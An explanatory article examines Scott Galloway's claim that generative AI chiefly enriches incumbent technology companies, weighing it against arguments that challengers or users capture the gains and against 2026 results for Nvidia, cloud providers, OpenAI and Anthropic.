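# Scott Galloway's argument that generative AI strengthens the largest technology companies

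## Galloway's argument and its roots in The Four

Scott Galloway is a professor of marketing at New York University's Stern School of Business who has founded several companies and reaches a large audience through podcasts and a weekly newsletter. Since 2023 he has argued that most of the gains from generative AI, software that writes text or code and makes images on request, go to technology companies that were already dominant. The argument grew out of his book *The Four*, published five years before generative AI reached the public, and it supports his demand that governments break up the largest companies.

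Here, an incumbent is a company that dominated a technology market before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The incumbents are Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Apple, Meta (formerly Facebook) and the chip designer Nvidia. A challenger is a newer company that competes with them. Compute means the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models, and cloud providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent it out. Distribution is the means of getting a product to users, such as the default search engine on a phone or a bundle of office software. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, are hard to classify because they are young companies that compete with Google but have taken large sums from incumbents.

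### The Four and its eight traits

In *The Four*, Galloway (2017) asked how Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google had become so powerful in two decades. He credited them with creating $2.3 trillion of new wealth and thought hardly anyone was left who could threaten them except each other.

His explanation starts with instinct. In an interview about the book, he told Knowledge at Wharton that people ask Google the questions they once asked a god, turn to Facebook for love and to Amazon to satisfy the urge to own more than they need, and carry an iPhone to show that they would make a good mate. This is the best-known part of the book and the hardest to test, and his later writing about AI makes little use of it.

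Galloway's argument about AI carries over what *The Four* said about money. According to *The Four*, Amazon raised $2.1 billion from investors before it more or less broke even, while most successful start-ups of the 1990s raised less than $50 million before showing a return. Investors also valued Amazon at forty times its profits, against about eight times for most retailers. Amazon spent this cheap capital on things rivals could not copy. A passage reproduced in *Notes from The Four* says that Amazon looked for an advantage so expensive that nobody else could afford it, whereas most boards look for the largest advantage they can get for the least money. Amazon lost $5 billion on shipping in 2015, and other retailers had to match its prices and delivery times without its funds. Galloway calls physical assets of this kind, such as warehouses or Apple's shops, "analog moats".

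The book also describes how the Four control access to customers. Facebook encouraged big brands to build communities of followers on its site, then cut the share of those followers who saw a brand's posts from 100% to single digits. A brand that wanted to reach the rest had to buy advertising. The Four could also buy young companies that looked as if they might become rivals. Facebook paid nearly $20 billion for WhatsApp, a messaging company with fifty employees.

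Galloway condensed his findings into what he called the T Algorithm, eight traits that he found in all four companies and expected in any company on its way to a market value of a trillion dollars. (Market value is the price of all of a company's shares, so it reflects the profits that investors expect and not money already earned.) The review *What it takes to become a trillion-dollar company* quotes his definitions, which come to this:

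1. Product differentiation: the product stands out, either in itself or in the way customers find, buy and receive it.
2. Visionary capital: the company raises money cheaply by telling investors a bold and simple story.
3. Global reach: the product sells across borders.
4. Likability: a name for good citizenship shields the company from bad publicity.
5. Vertical integration: the company controls the customer's experience at the point of purchase.
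6. AI: the company has data and knows how to use it.
7. Accelerant: talented people want to work there because the job speeds up their careers.
8. Geography: a world-class technical university is close by.

By "AI", the sixth trait, Galloway meant a company's "access to, and facility with, data", together with software that uses the data to improve the product slightly on every visit. This has little to do with chatbots. His model case was Google, a product that becomes more valuable the more people use it.

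The list is weak as a theory of dominance because Galloway drew it from four winners without also looking for companies that had the same traits and failed. He didn't think the traits made any company's position permanent, and in the book he expected a fifth company to join the Four or, more likely, replace one of them. Microsoft, which is prominent in his later argument, is missing only because he thought of it as a company that sells to businesses. He told Knowledge at Wharton that it was probably already the fifth horseman.

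### Compute and cheap capital

Training a large AI model takes many specialised chips, and Galloway early on expected the suppliers of computing power to profit from generative AI before anyone else. In a 2023 keynote, summarised in Nordic Business Forum's *Scott Galloway*, he sorted the winners into three groups: suppliers of infrastructure, builders of large language models (the systems behind chatbots), and companies that build applications for users. He estimated that cloud providers received 10% to 20% of all revenue from language models, and that new generative AI companies spent 80% to 90% of their venture capital on cloud services. The two ranges are compatible because start-ups in a young industry have few paying customers and pay most of their computing bills with investors' money. The summary gives no source for either range.

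Cheap capital plays the same role in this argument as it did in *The Four*. An incumbent can pay for data centres from the profits of its existing business, while a challenger has to persuade investors again at every funding round. In *Techno-Narcissism*, Galloway (2023) grouped cheap capital with regulatory capture, in which companies shape the regulation meant to restrain them, as ways established companies suppress young competitors. He also included loud warnings about AI catastrophe, which he thought might lead governments to license only a favoured few. His example of an incumbent doing this was OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT less than seven months earlier.

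Other writers have argued more forcefully that challengers must rely on the largest technology companies. The Nation's *Silicon Landlords* endorses the view that companies hoping to build their own large models have "little alternative" to Microsoft, Google or Amazon, because smaller firms can scarcely afford to buy and maintain the hardware. Even OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to its models in exchange for compute. Newsday's *Big Tech has a troubling stranglehold on artificial intelligence* predicted that for at least a year or so most of the profit from AI services would go to companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. It contrasted these established companies with the upstart suppliers who grew rich from the California Gold Rush.

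Economists who study competition call the danger foreclosure. In input foreclosure, a company that sells something its rivals need withholds it or raises the price to weaken them. In customer foreclosure, a company that controls the route to buyers closes that route to rivals. A cloud provider with its own AI models could try input foreclosure against a challenger that rents its servers. But if it turned the challenger away, it would lose the rent, and the challenger might move to another cloud provider. The tactic is profitable only if the gain from weakening a rival exceeds the lost rent and no other supplier steps in.

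Incumbents can gain without shutting anyone out of the market. In a hypothetical example, a start-up earns $100 a month from subscribers to an AI writing tool. It pays a cloud provider $40 for compute, leaving $60 for staff, marketing and everything else. The cloud provider spends $25 of its $40 on Nvidia chips and keeps $15 for electricity, buildings and profit.

If the start-up succeeds and its subscription revenue grows tenfold to $1,000, the cloud provider receives $400 and pays $250 of that to Nvidia, assuming the proportions hold. If the cloud provider also owns a fifth of the start-up's shares, it receives a fifth of any dividend. If a rival start-up wins all the customers instead, it also needs compute, so a cloud provider still gets paid. The payments stop only if customers give up on such tools. Even then, Nvidia has already sold its chips, and the cloud provider bears the loss.

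So the suppliers get paid whichever start-up wins, but they don't necessarily take most of the gains, since the successful start-up still has $600 of its $1,000 after paying for compute. The result also depends heavily on start-ups spending $40 of every $100 in sales on compute. If cheaper models cut that to $4, start-ups' sales would have to be ten times higher for the cloud provider and Nvidia to earn the same income. To take the larger share, incumbents need advantages beyond the rent on their machines, and Galloway found these in data, distribution and ownership.

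### Data and defaults

Galloway's fullest account of data concerns search. *Searching for a Breakup* (2023), which he wrote as a federal court in Washington began hearing the US Justice Department's case against Google, describes a loop that keeps a dominant search engine dominant. Google sees which results people click and uses that data to improve its results and aim its advertisements better. The advertisements then bring in more money, and the improved results keep users coming back, so Google begins the next round with more data than any rival has.

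He said Google handled about 9 billion searches a day, against 400 million on Microsoft's Bing, and had a 30% higher click-through rate (the share of people shown an advertisement who click on it). With 22.5 times as many searches and that higher click-through rate, Google would get about 29 times as many clicks if both companies showed the same number of advertisements per search.

The figures show that the gap is large, but they are weaker evidence of its cause. Google also has far more advertisers than Bing, so it is more likely to have a relevant advertisement to show, regardless of how much it knows about the person searching. Galloway's loop may well be real, but a difference in click-through rates cannot separate the effect of data from the effect of size.

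It is even less clear how the loop applies to generative AI. The company that runs a chatbot collects a record of what users asked and whether the answers satisfied them. In 2023 the most talked-about chatbot belonged to OpenAI, so a loop of this kind could lift a challenger past an incumbent. Galloway at times expected something close to that. In GZERO Media's *AI's search revolution* he suggested that systems like ChatGPT could disrupt search by giving one accurate answer instead of many. At the Nordic Business Forum he guessed that ChatGPT's single answer was 70% or 80% right and thought consumers would prefer it to millions of links. *Searching for a Breakup* ends by naming AI as the likely source of Google's next challengers, provided that Google cannot stifle them early. By March 2024 Galloway had picked Alphabet as the large technology stock most likely to beat its peers that year,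 because he thought investors had punished it too heavily for its feeble response to AI.

The essay is stronger on distribution. Google handled more than 90% of search queries, and 95% of those on mobile devices. Galloway attributed this to its control of Android, the most widely used mobile operating system, and to the more than $10 billion a year it paid to be the default search engine on other companies' phones and computers. Google said it led because it had the best product, but Galloway asked why the best product would need those payments to be the default.

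Many people never change a default, so even the maker of the best search engine has reason to pay for that position, if only to stop a rival from buying it. Google's payments are good evidence that defaults influence which search engine people use, but they don't show how many people would leave Google if they had to choose a search engine on their phone.

Galloway compared the payments with Microsoft's conduct in the 1990s, when it gave its Explorer browser away with Windows and made deals with computer manufacturers to set Explorer as the default, in order to stop a younger company, Netscape. This is bundling, which means selling or giving away one product together with another that customers already use. Microsoft could do the same with AI by putting an assistant inside Word and Excel, and Google could put one on Android phones, while a challenger has to persuade each user to try something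 new. Yet ChatGPT, whose success started the AI contest, needed no default position. According to Galloway's *Techno-Narcissism*, it reached a million users in five days, while Facebook took ten months. Defaults matter most when rival products are so similar that few people bother to switch.

### Stakes in challengers and "OpenVidia"

An incumbent may own part of a challenger it cannot beat. In Tech.eu's May 2024 interview *'It's frightening how concentrated this industry is'*, Galloway said that OpenAI "should be called Microsoft AI". He said that Microsoft controlled it, and that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity had taken big investments from the same group of large companies. He concluded that most of the gains were going to the same players as before.

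If Galloway is right about control, the most successful new AI companies are branches of the old ones rather than challengers to them. But "controls" is a strong word for Microsoft's position with OpenAI. Microsoft had put about $10 billion into OpenAI, held an exclusive licence to its models and supplied its compute. That gave it a share in OpenAI's success and a strong bargaining position, which are not the same as the power to decide what OpenAI builds or whom it competes with. Galloway's financial point holds even without control, because part of the money that a cloud provider invests in an AI company returns to it as payment for compute, and its stake gains value if the company does well.

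In *2025 Predictions*, published on 3 January, Galloway (2025) coined the name "OpenVidia" for OpenAI and Nvidia, which in his view dominated AI. OpenAI had doubled its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) to $3.4 billion in six months, and ChatGPT accounted for 56% of paid subscriptions to language models. Nvidia's revenue over the previous twelve months was $96 billion, four times its total for 2022. Scientific papers cited Nvidia's chips 19 times as often as those of all its competitors combined. Galloway uses such citations to judge whether a technology will last.

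On these figures, Nvidia's revenue was about 28 times OpenAI's. That fits the example of the start-up, in which the seller of chips gets its money early and from every side. OpenAI fits the argument less well. If it is really Microsoft AI, "OpenVidia" is a story about incumbents, but if it is independent, a challenger became one of the field's two dominant firms within about two years. heise's *Scott Galloway* reported that Galloway, at a conference in Hamburg, called OpenAI completely overrated but still expected "OpenVidia" to dominate the year.

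In the same predictions, Galloway wrote that investors had added $8.2 trillion to the combined market value of six companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia) since the launch of ChatGPT. That is more than the entire US federal budget for 2024, which he gave as $6.8 trillion, and he wrote that so far "the benefits of AI have accrued to existing players". The $8.2 trillion includes gains from all causes, including sales of iPhones, online shopping and advertising. The starting date also makes the growth look larger, because technology shares had fallen steeply during 2022 and some of the later rise was recovery. Share prices can also fall again, and in *2026 Predictions* Galloway (2025) warned that those of AI companies would.

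Galloway made these points about capital, data, defaults and ownership in separate essays, talks and interviews. He comes closest to combining them in a passage about Meta, which he named the AI company of 2025. He pointed to its distribution, with nine out of ten internet users outside China active on its platforms. Meta also had more human language to train models on than Google Search, Reddit, Wikipedia and X combined, and had bought more of Nvidia's Hopper chips than any US company except Microsoft. Meta's data advantage was a stock of text for training models, whereas the one he described in the essay on search came from Google watching what people clicked. The passage does not explain how Meta would turn these advantages into a product that people want. In the same list of predictions, Galloway expects the next gains to go to companies that use AI to do work such as accounting and customer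 service with fewer people, and he does not say they must be old or large.

Five weeks later, in the opening of *A New AI World* (2025), Galloway described a general pattern in which a handful of chief executives use a good story to raise cheap capital, overwhelm their competitors with it, capture their regulators and create trillions of dollars for shareholders. He said search, e-commerce, social media and streaming had all followed this pattern. He then asked which companies would do the same with AI, and answered that perhaps none would.

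## The case that challengers or users take the gains

There are two main objections to Galloway's original argument. The first is that new companies will overtake the incumbents, as Microsoft and Intel once overtook the makers of mainframe computers. The second is that AI suppliers, old and new, will compete so hard that most of the value goes to the people and businesses that use AI. Writers often treat these as a single objection, but they conflict, because a price war would keep a challenger from earning the large profits it needs to outgrow Google.

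### Technology that helps incumbents and technology that hurts them

The argument for challengers usually starts from Clayton Christensen's 1997 book *The Innovator's Dilemma*. Christensen called a technology sustaining if it improves an established product in ways that mainstream customers already value. A disruptive technology is worse by those standards at first, but it is cheaper, simpler or more convenient, which attracts a few new customers. Managers of the established company are right to think their own product is better, until the new one improves. Kodak invented the digital camera but made its money from film, which digital cameras don't need. Its share price peaked in 1997, and it went bankrupt in 2012.

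In January 2023 Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, applied this distinction to the five largest technology companies. He first amended the theory to say that disruptive products do come from companies new to a market, but those companies are not always young. Start-ups led most of the early internet, but established companies came to dominate smartphones (Apple and Google) and built most cloud computing infrastructure (Amazon, Microsoft and Google). So even if AI is disruptive, a different incumbent may profit from it.

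Thompson repeated the exercise in June 2025, in Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five*.

| Company | January 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Free image models small enough to run on an iPhone make its devices more useful | Sustaining, although Apple's own AI is far behind |
| Amazon | Rents out chips, but could buy too many or too few | Sustaining for the cloud business, with a stable partner in Anthropic |
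| Meta | Better-aimed advertisements, from an investment only Google can match | Sustaining, but chatbots compete for users' attention |
| Google | Possibly disruptive to search | Disruptive to search, promising for its cloud business |
| Microsoft | Best placed, as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and a seller of subscriptions | Sustaining for the cloud business, possibly disruptive to office software if AI replaces office workers |

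Both times, Thompson thought Google faced the clearest threat, because it charges advertisers when a user clicks on an advertisement, and a chatbot that gives the right answer at once leaves the user with nothing to choose. He admitted that he had predicted the peak of Google's search business once before and been badly wrong. By 2025 he thought Google had done better than he expected, since it had added AI summaries to search and so far kept its advertising income from each search steady.

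Thompson's analysis suggests that challengers are more likely to join the largest technology companies than to replace them. In 2023 he thought OpenAI had the best chance of becoming the next one. In 2025 he wrote that ChatGPT had won the consumer market and was more likely to extend its lead than lose it. Anthropic's position among software developers was strong but riskier than OpenAI's with consumers, because developers can easily switch to another company's model.

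In *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) surveyed research on three markets: the data that companies use to train a model, the data the model needs for each new prediction, and the predictions themselves. He found that an incumbent's lead is temporary if challengers can buy the data they lack, but can last if nobody will sell. An incumbent could share its data at almost no cost and still have it. But in slides for a talk in October 2024, Gans explained that a company may refuse to sell training data because the buyer could become the rival that displaces it.

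Gans therefore doesn't regard market power in AI as inevitable, but he also doesn't expect competition alone to remove it. A summary of his paper *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2024/2026) quotes his conclusion that how market power will affect these markets is "an open question". It also reports his warning that a company active in all three markets may benefit in each from its presence in the other two, which makes entry harder for a rival that has to compete in all three at once.

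*Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, from the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, argues more confidently that data does not keep challengers out, because developers can already get training data free or buy it in thriving markets. That is plausible for text, and OpenAI's early success supports it, but it is less convincing for records of what people click, which Google has little reason to sell. A market in data also would not make compute cheaper. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, found fierce competition among the makers of large models, but also economies of scale that may push the market towards fewer companies.

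### "A New AI World"

Galloway came to the claim about users after share prices fell in January 2025. DeepSeek, an AI company owned by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, had released a model that seemed almost as good as OpenAI's at a much lower cost. The model was open-weight, meaning that DeepSeek published its trained parameters and anyone with enough compute could run it. DeepSeek's chatbot reached first place among free apps in Apple's store, according to New York Magazine's *DeepSeek May Be the Walmart of AI*. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost more than half a trillion dollars of market value, as investors feared that good models would need far fewer chips.

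Eleven days later Galloway published "A New AI World". He credited Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong with the idea that AI might become much more competitive, with consumers capturing much of its value. Galloway went further and wrote that the winners would be "stakeholders, not shareholders". He said AI could be "enormously valuable, and at the same time a lousy business", like email, where users might get 99% of the value and the makers 1%.

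Galloway wrote that DeepSeek reportedly cost $5 million to train, against $100 million for OpenAI's model. His DeepSeek figure is about right for the final training run but too low for the cost of developing the model. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model puts the final run at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and leaves out earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek also still relied on Nvidia, which designed the H800 as a weaker chip for sale in China.

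The correction weakens the claim about challengers more than the claim about users. It means a company with only $5 million could not have built DeepSeek's model from scratch. But once DeepSeek published the model, other companies could run it without paying for the research behind it.

Galloway named three kinds of technology whose benefits spread widely. Governments or universities develop the first kind, which includes the internet, GPS and vaccines. The second kind is open-source or in the public domain, like the Linux operating system and Wikipedia. The third is too foundational for anyone to monopolise, like bicycles, sanitation and aeroplanes.

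These features are a poor guide to who earns the profits. Galloway counts GPS among the public technologies, but a few paragraphs earlier he lists it with search and streaming as a source of companies worth more than a trillion dollars. Both can be true, because companies can build very profitable businesses on a free technology, as Google and Amazon did on the internet. Calling a technology "too foundational to be monopolised" also comes close to assuming what Galloway wants to prove. AI has the other two features only in part, because companies paid for the leading models, Google invented the transformer design behind them, and the makers of many of the best models keep the parameters secret.

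### Airlines, personal computers and vaccines

Galloway's comparisons are more useful than his list, and he starts with air travel. He had just flown from London to New York in seven hours, on a route where the cheapest tickets cost $400. Sixty years earlier, his mother had crossed the Atlantic by steamship, which took seven days and cost four times as much. He argues that passengers and society captured most of that improvement, while airlines earned thin profits for years and then lost them all in bad years. His example of a bad year is 2020, when the industry lost $128 billion. But the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet that year, so the loss is weak evidence about competition.

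There are still good reasons to expect airlines to earn little in normal times. One company's seat is much like another's, and travellers can compare fares in minutes. A flight costs nearly as much to run half-empty as full, so an airline with unsold seats will cut fares below each passenger's share of the cost to fill them.

Companies that make AI models share some of these problems. They spend heavily on training and data centres before the first sale, and their chips earn nothing when idle, just as empty seats earn airlines nothing. Their products are also similar, and business customers can switch. But many airlines can buy the same aircraft, while few companies can afford to train a leading model. The comparison also leaves out suppliers such as Nvidia, which earn money whichever model maker wins.

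Personal computers show this more clearly. They had already transformed office work by 2006, when Galloway sat on the board of Gateway, by his account the second-largest computer maker by units sold. The directors sold the company to Acer after its chief executive warned that it might run out of money. Users gained enormously from PCs and most manufacturers earned little, but Thompson's history of the industry has two big winners, Intel and Microsoft. They sold the chip and the operating system inside almost every machine, and became some of the most valuable companies in the world. If AI follows the same pattern, Galloway was right about OpenAI but wrong about Nvidia.

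The comparison with vaccines is the weakest. Moderna's shares fell about 93%, from nearly $500 at the height of the pandemic to $33 when Galloway wrote, largely because the emergency ended and people needed fewer doses. Businesses that come to rely on AI, by contrast, will keep paying for it every month.

Shareholders could still gain the trillions of dollars that Galloway thought might never come, even under his split, in which users keep 99% of the value AI creates and suppliers keep 1%. If AI created $10 trillion of value a year, suppliers would make $100 billion in annual profit. By Galloway's figures, Amazon's shares traded at 33 times its profits in 2025. At that ratio, $100 billion in annual profit would be worth $3.3 trillion.

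How much users gain depends on the prices suppliers can charge. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a single powerful supplier that charges businesses one fee for access and another for each use. The usage fee raises their costs, and the access fee reduces the number and variety of businesses that can enter the market. If a regulator caps only one fee, the supplier recovers the money through the other. So users' gains depend on having a rival supplier to turn to, however useful AI is.

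### Open-weight models and the price of AI

On that point, the evidence since "A New AI World" mostly favours Galloway. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) reports that the quality-adjusted price of using language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. The number of developers working on language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 to 47. Eight of them, including both incumbents and newer companies, offered a model that no rival beat on quality at its price, compared with two developers three years earlier. A model usually held that position for only a few months.

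The same study gives reasons not to expect this everywhere. Three companies had 74% of the cloud market in 2023, and Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. Customers may also spend more even as prices fall, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, process far more text per task than chatbots do.

Open-weight models limit what other companies can charge. Patience (2026) points out in *Patience on AI* that they can do this without winning many customers, because a buyer who could run a nearly equivalent model will not pay much more for a closed one. By late 2026, the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. That lag probably lets the leading companies charge more for the hardest work, while routine tasks go to whichever model is cheapest.

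However, a model with a lower price per token (a word or fragment of a word) is not always cheaper to use. Thompson (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, compared Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best in July 2026, with OpenAI's Sol. A million tokens of output cost $15 from Kimi and $30 from Sol, so the two cost the same if Kimi needs twice as many tokens to reach the same answer. Thompson cited reports that Kimi needs significantly more tokens, and he concluded that the leading American labs would be fine.

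Incumbents sometimes want models to be cheap. Thompson explained in 2023 that demand for a product rises when the things people use with it get cheaper, so a company gains by driving down their prices. In October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a large model that runs on two desktop computers. Meta can afford to give a model away because it earns its money from advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no such business. Thompson argued in 2025 that if China turned both chips and models into cheap commodities, the largest technology companies would benefit most and Nvidia would lose. Users and most incumbents would then gain, and the challengers would lose.

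Users' gains also depend on governments allowing the competition to continue. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, argues that the American companies would like to stop competing with one another and be protected from China, and that warnings about the dangers of AI could help them get that protection. Some users are also better placed to benefit than others. The OECD paper *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) found signs that generative AI creates openings for smaller companies, but also that it favours those with stronger existing capabilities.

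### Galloway's position since December 2025

By December 2025 Galloway again expected an incumbent to win. "OpenVidia", the duopoly of OpenAI and Nvidia that he had expected to dominate 2025, was under threat. He wrote that OpenAI "could be our era's Netscape", a disruptor that succeeds briefly before an incumbent overtakes it. His main candidate for that incumbent was Alphabet, which he thought arguably had the greatest concentration of AI talent.

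Two points in the same predictions are hard to reconcile with a return to incumbents. He wrote that Anthropic, a challenger, had taken the lead among business customers. He also expected China to flood the market with cheap models, as it had once done with steel, and so squeeze the profit margins of the "Mag 7" (the six incumbents plus the carmaker Tesla). As evidence, he said that 80% of the start-ups backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz used open-source Chinese models. That figure does not show how much the start-ups used those models, or how much they still paid American companies.

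His favourite large technology stock was nevertheless Amazon, one of the seven. He reasoned that the biggest gains for shareholders would go to companies that use AI built by others, and that cheap models would help Amazon automate its warehouses. He did not consider that cheap models could also hurt Amazon's cloud business if customers needed less compute.

Galloway backed a challenger in February 2026, when he predicted that Anthropic would be worth more than OpenAI within twelve months (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Scott Galloway on why that Anthropic Super Bowl ad got under Sam Altman's skin*). He compared OpenAI to Gateway, which sold to consumers, and Anthropic to Dell, which sold to businesses and won. A year earlier he had used Gateway as proof that making computers was a bad business. Later in 2026 his company, Prof G Media, advertised its podcast episode *OpenAI's Week From Hell* with the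 words "Scott called it. Anthropic has dethroned OpenAI."

In the autumn, Galloway again described the gains as going to a few. In *Oppenheimer, Inc*, written in September, Galloway (2026) was certain that "a small number of players" were capturing staggering economic gains and leaving the risks to the public. He named Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. He also wrote that the public was benefiting, citing an AI system for detecting sepsis that had helped the Cleveland Clinic cut deaths from the condition by 41%. In *Spy vs. AI*, written in November, Galloway (2026) called Nvidia the linchpin of a technology on which America had bet its economy.

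These views are only partly consistent. If models are cheap and easy to replace, leadership should pass quickly from one maker to another, and Galloway's changing favourites and his preference for Amazon both fit that. But "stakeholders, not shareholders" is hard to reconcile with a few companies capturing staggering gains, unless those gains are mostly rises in share prices that competition will later reverse. Since 2023 he has repeatedly said that a few companies take most of the money, but he has been much less consistent about whether they are the established ones.

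## Who has gained so far

The generative AI business has four layers. Nvidia designs chips, cloud providers rent them out, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train models on them, and some of those models end up in consumer products like ChatGPT. One layer's revenue is often the next layer's cost, so adding the layers' revenues together would count the same dollar several times. Galloway's original argument holds up best for the incumbents that sell compute and worst for the companies that make models.

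### Chips

NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of this, 110% more than a year earlier. Its gross margin, the share of sales left after the cost of making the product, was 74.8%, and its net profit was $65.3 billion. Suppliers of AI could have followed the path of either Intel or Gateway in the personal computer industry, and these results look like Intel's.

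Nvidia also depends less on other incumbents than it did a year earlier. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports from the company's filing that $60.1 billion of data-centre revenue came from the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds and other businesses. Revenue from the second group had grown 195% in a year, which implies that the largest companies' share fell from about 69% to 56%.

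Nvidia could lose some of its gains if demand drops, because its supply commitments, which rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a quarter, would become a heavy burden. It could also face more competition from Amazon, which intends to sell its own AI chips outside its cloud by the end of 2027, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026).

### Cloud services

All three large cloud providers are growing fast. Amazon (2026) announced that its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had its fastest growth in nearly five years. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft disclosed quarterly revenue for its Azure cloud for the first time. The figures below cover July to September 2026, and the last column gives each company's total capital spending (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres).

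| Cloud business | Revenue | Growth over a year | Company's capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS (Amazon) | $46.0 billion | 39% | $75.9 billion |
| Azure (Microsoft) | $33.2 billion | 48% | $45.2 billion |
| Google Cloud (Alphabet) | $30.7 billion | 103% | $51.4 billion |

AWS's operating profit rose 55% to $17.8 billion (Xinhua, *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines*, 2026), and Google Cloud's tripled from a year earlier to $11.1 billion (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026).

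The cash position is much worse. The three companies' capital spending was $172.5 billion, compared with $109.9 billion of cloud revenue. Some of the spending is unrelated to AI, since Amazon's total includes warehouse robots and satellites. But Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, was minus $42.4 billion over twelve months. Gerut (2026) reports in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion in a single quarter.

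A business can be very profitable and still short of cash because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its expected life. If a cloud provider buys a $50,000 server and expects it to last five years, it pays the full $50,000 now but subtracts only $10,000 a year from its profit. So today's cloud profits are accurate only if the servers last as long as the companies assume and customers keep renting them.

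Microsoft's commercial customers have signed contracts for $677 billion of future services, and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a backlog of $578 billion. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that cloud providers can absorb short-term losses and still gain most in the long run, because building AI takes ever more compute. A forecast by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, is consistent with that argument. He expects six to eight comparable leading models within two or three years, with most businesses using several, and AWS can rent out all of them.

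### Models

Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion in combined annualised revenue by July 2026. Experienced forecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year.

When a company is growing, its annualised revenue exceeds the money it has received. OpenAI's sales from July to September were $10 billion, almost three times those of a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That is equivalent to $40 billion a year, but Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026) reports annualised revenue of $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months before. The reported figure is higher partly because sales in late September were above the quarter's average, and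 partly because OpenAI adds a projection of how much customers will use its products. Nvidia's profit for one quarter was more than $50 billion.

OpenAI also had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in that quarter, which Landymore says is more than Anthropic has lost in its whole history. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the prospectus for its stock-market listing (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, put the company's operating loss for 2025 at more than $8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that its cash flow had turned positive by the first half of 2026, at $3.9 billion, and that its growth slowed in the third quarter. The listing in November raised $81 billion.

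The challengers are at the front in model capability. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in November 2026, with 65 points on its Intelligence Index. The research group Epoch AI gave the same model a record 174 on an index that combines many benchmarks, and found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it. Google's Gemini 4 models compete with both for the lead. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44 on the Artificial Analysis index, though Meta also sells a stronger version. The advantages that led Galloway to name Meta the AI company of 2025 have not yet produced a leading model.

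### What incumbents own and what challengers owe

Galloway would reply that the incumbents own a good part of both challengers. The holdings below come from the companies' announcements and, for Alphabet, from court filings. Each is dated because later investments and share sales have changed the holdings.

| Incumbent | In OpenAI | In Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% (October 2025) | Up to $5 billion pledged (November 2025) |
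| Amazon | $50 billion pledged (February 2026) | $8 billion invested (by November 2024) |
| Alphabet | None announced | About 14% (early 2025) |
| Nvidia | $30 billion pledged (February 2026) | Up to $10 billion pledged (November 2025) |

The largest technology companies own stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, though others own most of both companies. Investors recently valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion and Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, so a 10% stake would be worth $125 billion in OpenAI and $150 billion in Anthropic on paper. Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its Anthropic stake in the third quarter of 2025 alone.

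The money that challengers have committed to spend with the incumbents may matter more. Rijo found that Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for compute, more than eight years of revenue at its first-half pace. The same three companies resell Anthropic's models. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments to all suppliers at roughly $800 billion. OpenAI promised in October 2025 to buy $250 billion of Azure services. These contracts run for years. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue now exceeds its compute costs, so Anthropic at least can pay its current bills.

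Galloway was wrong to claim in May 2024 that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, though he had reason to think Microsoft was powerful. Six months earlier, OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman and told Microsoft only shortly before. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and his staff, which helped to bring him back within days. It had influence but no vote on the board. Microsoft also didn't account for OpenAI as a company it controlled. A parent company must add the sales and costs of a company it controls to its own, but Microsoft treated OpenAI as an investment and recorded a share of OpenAI's losses.

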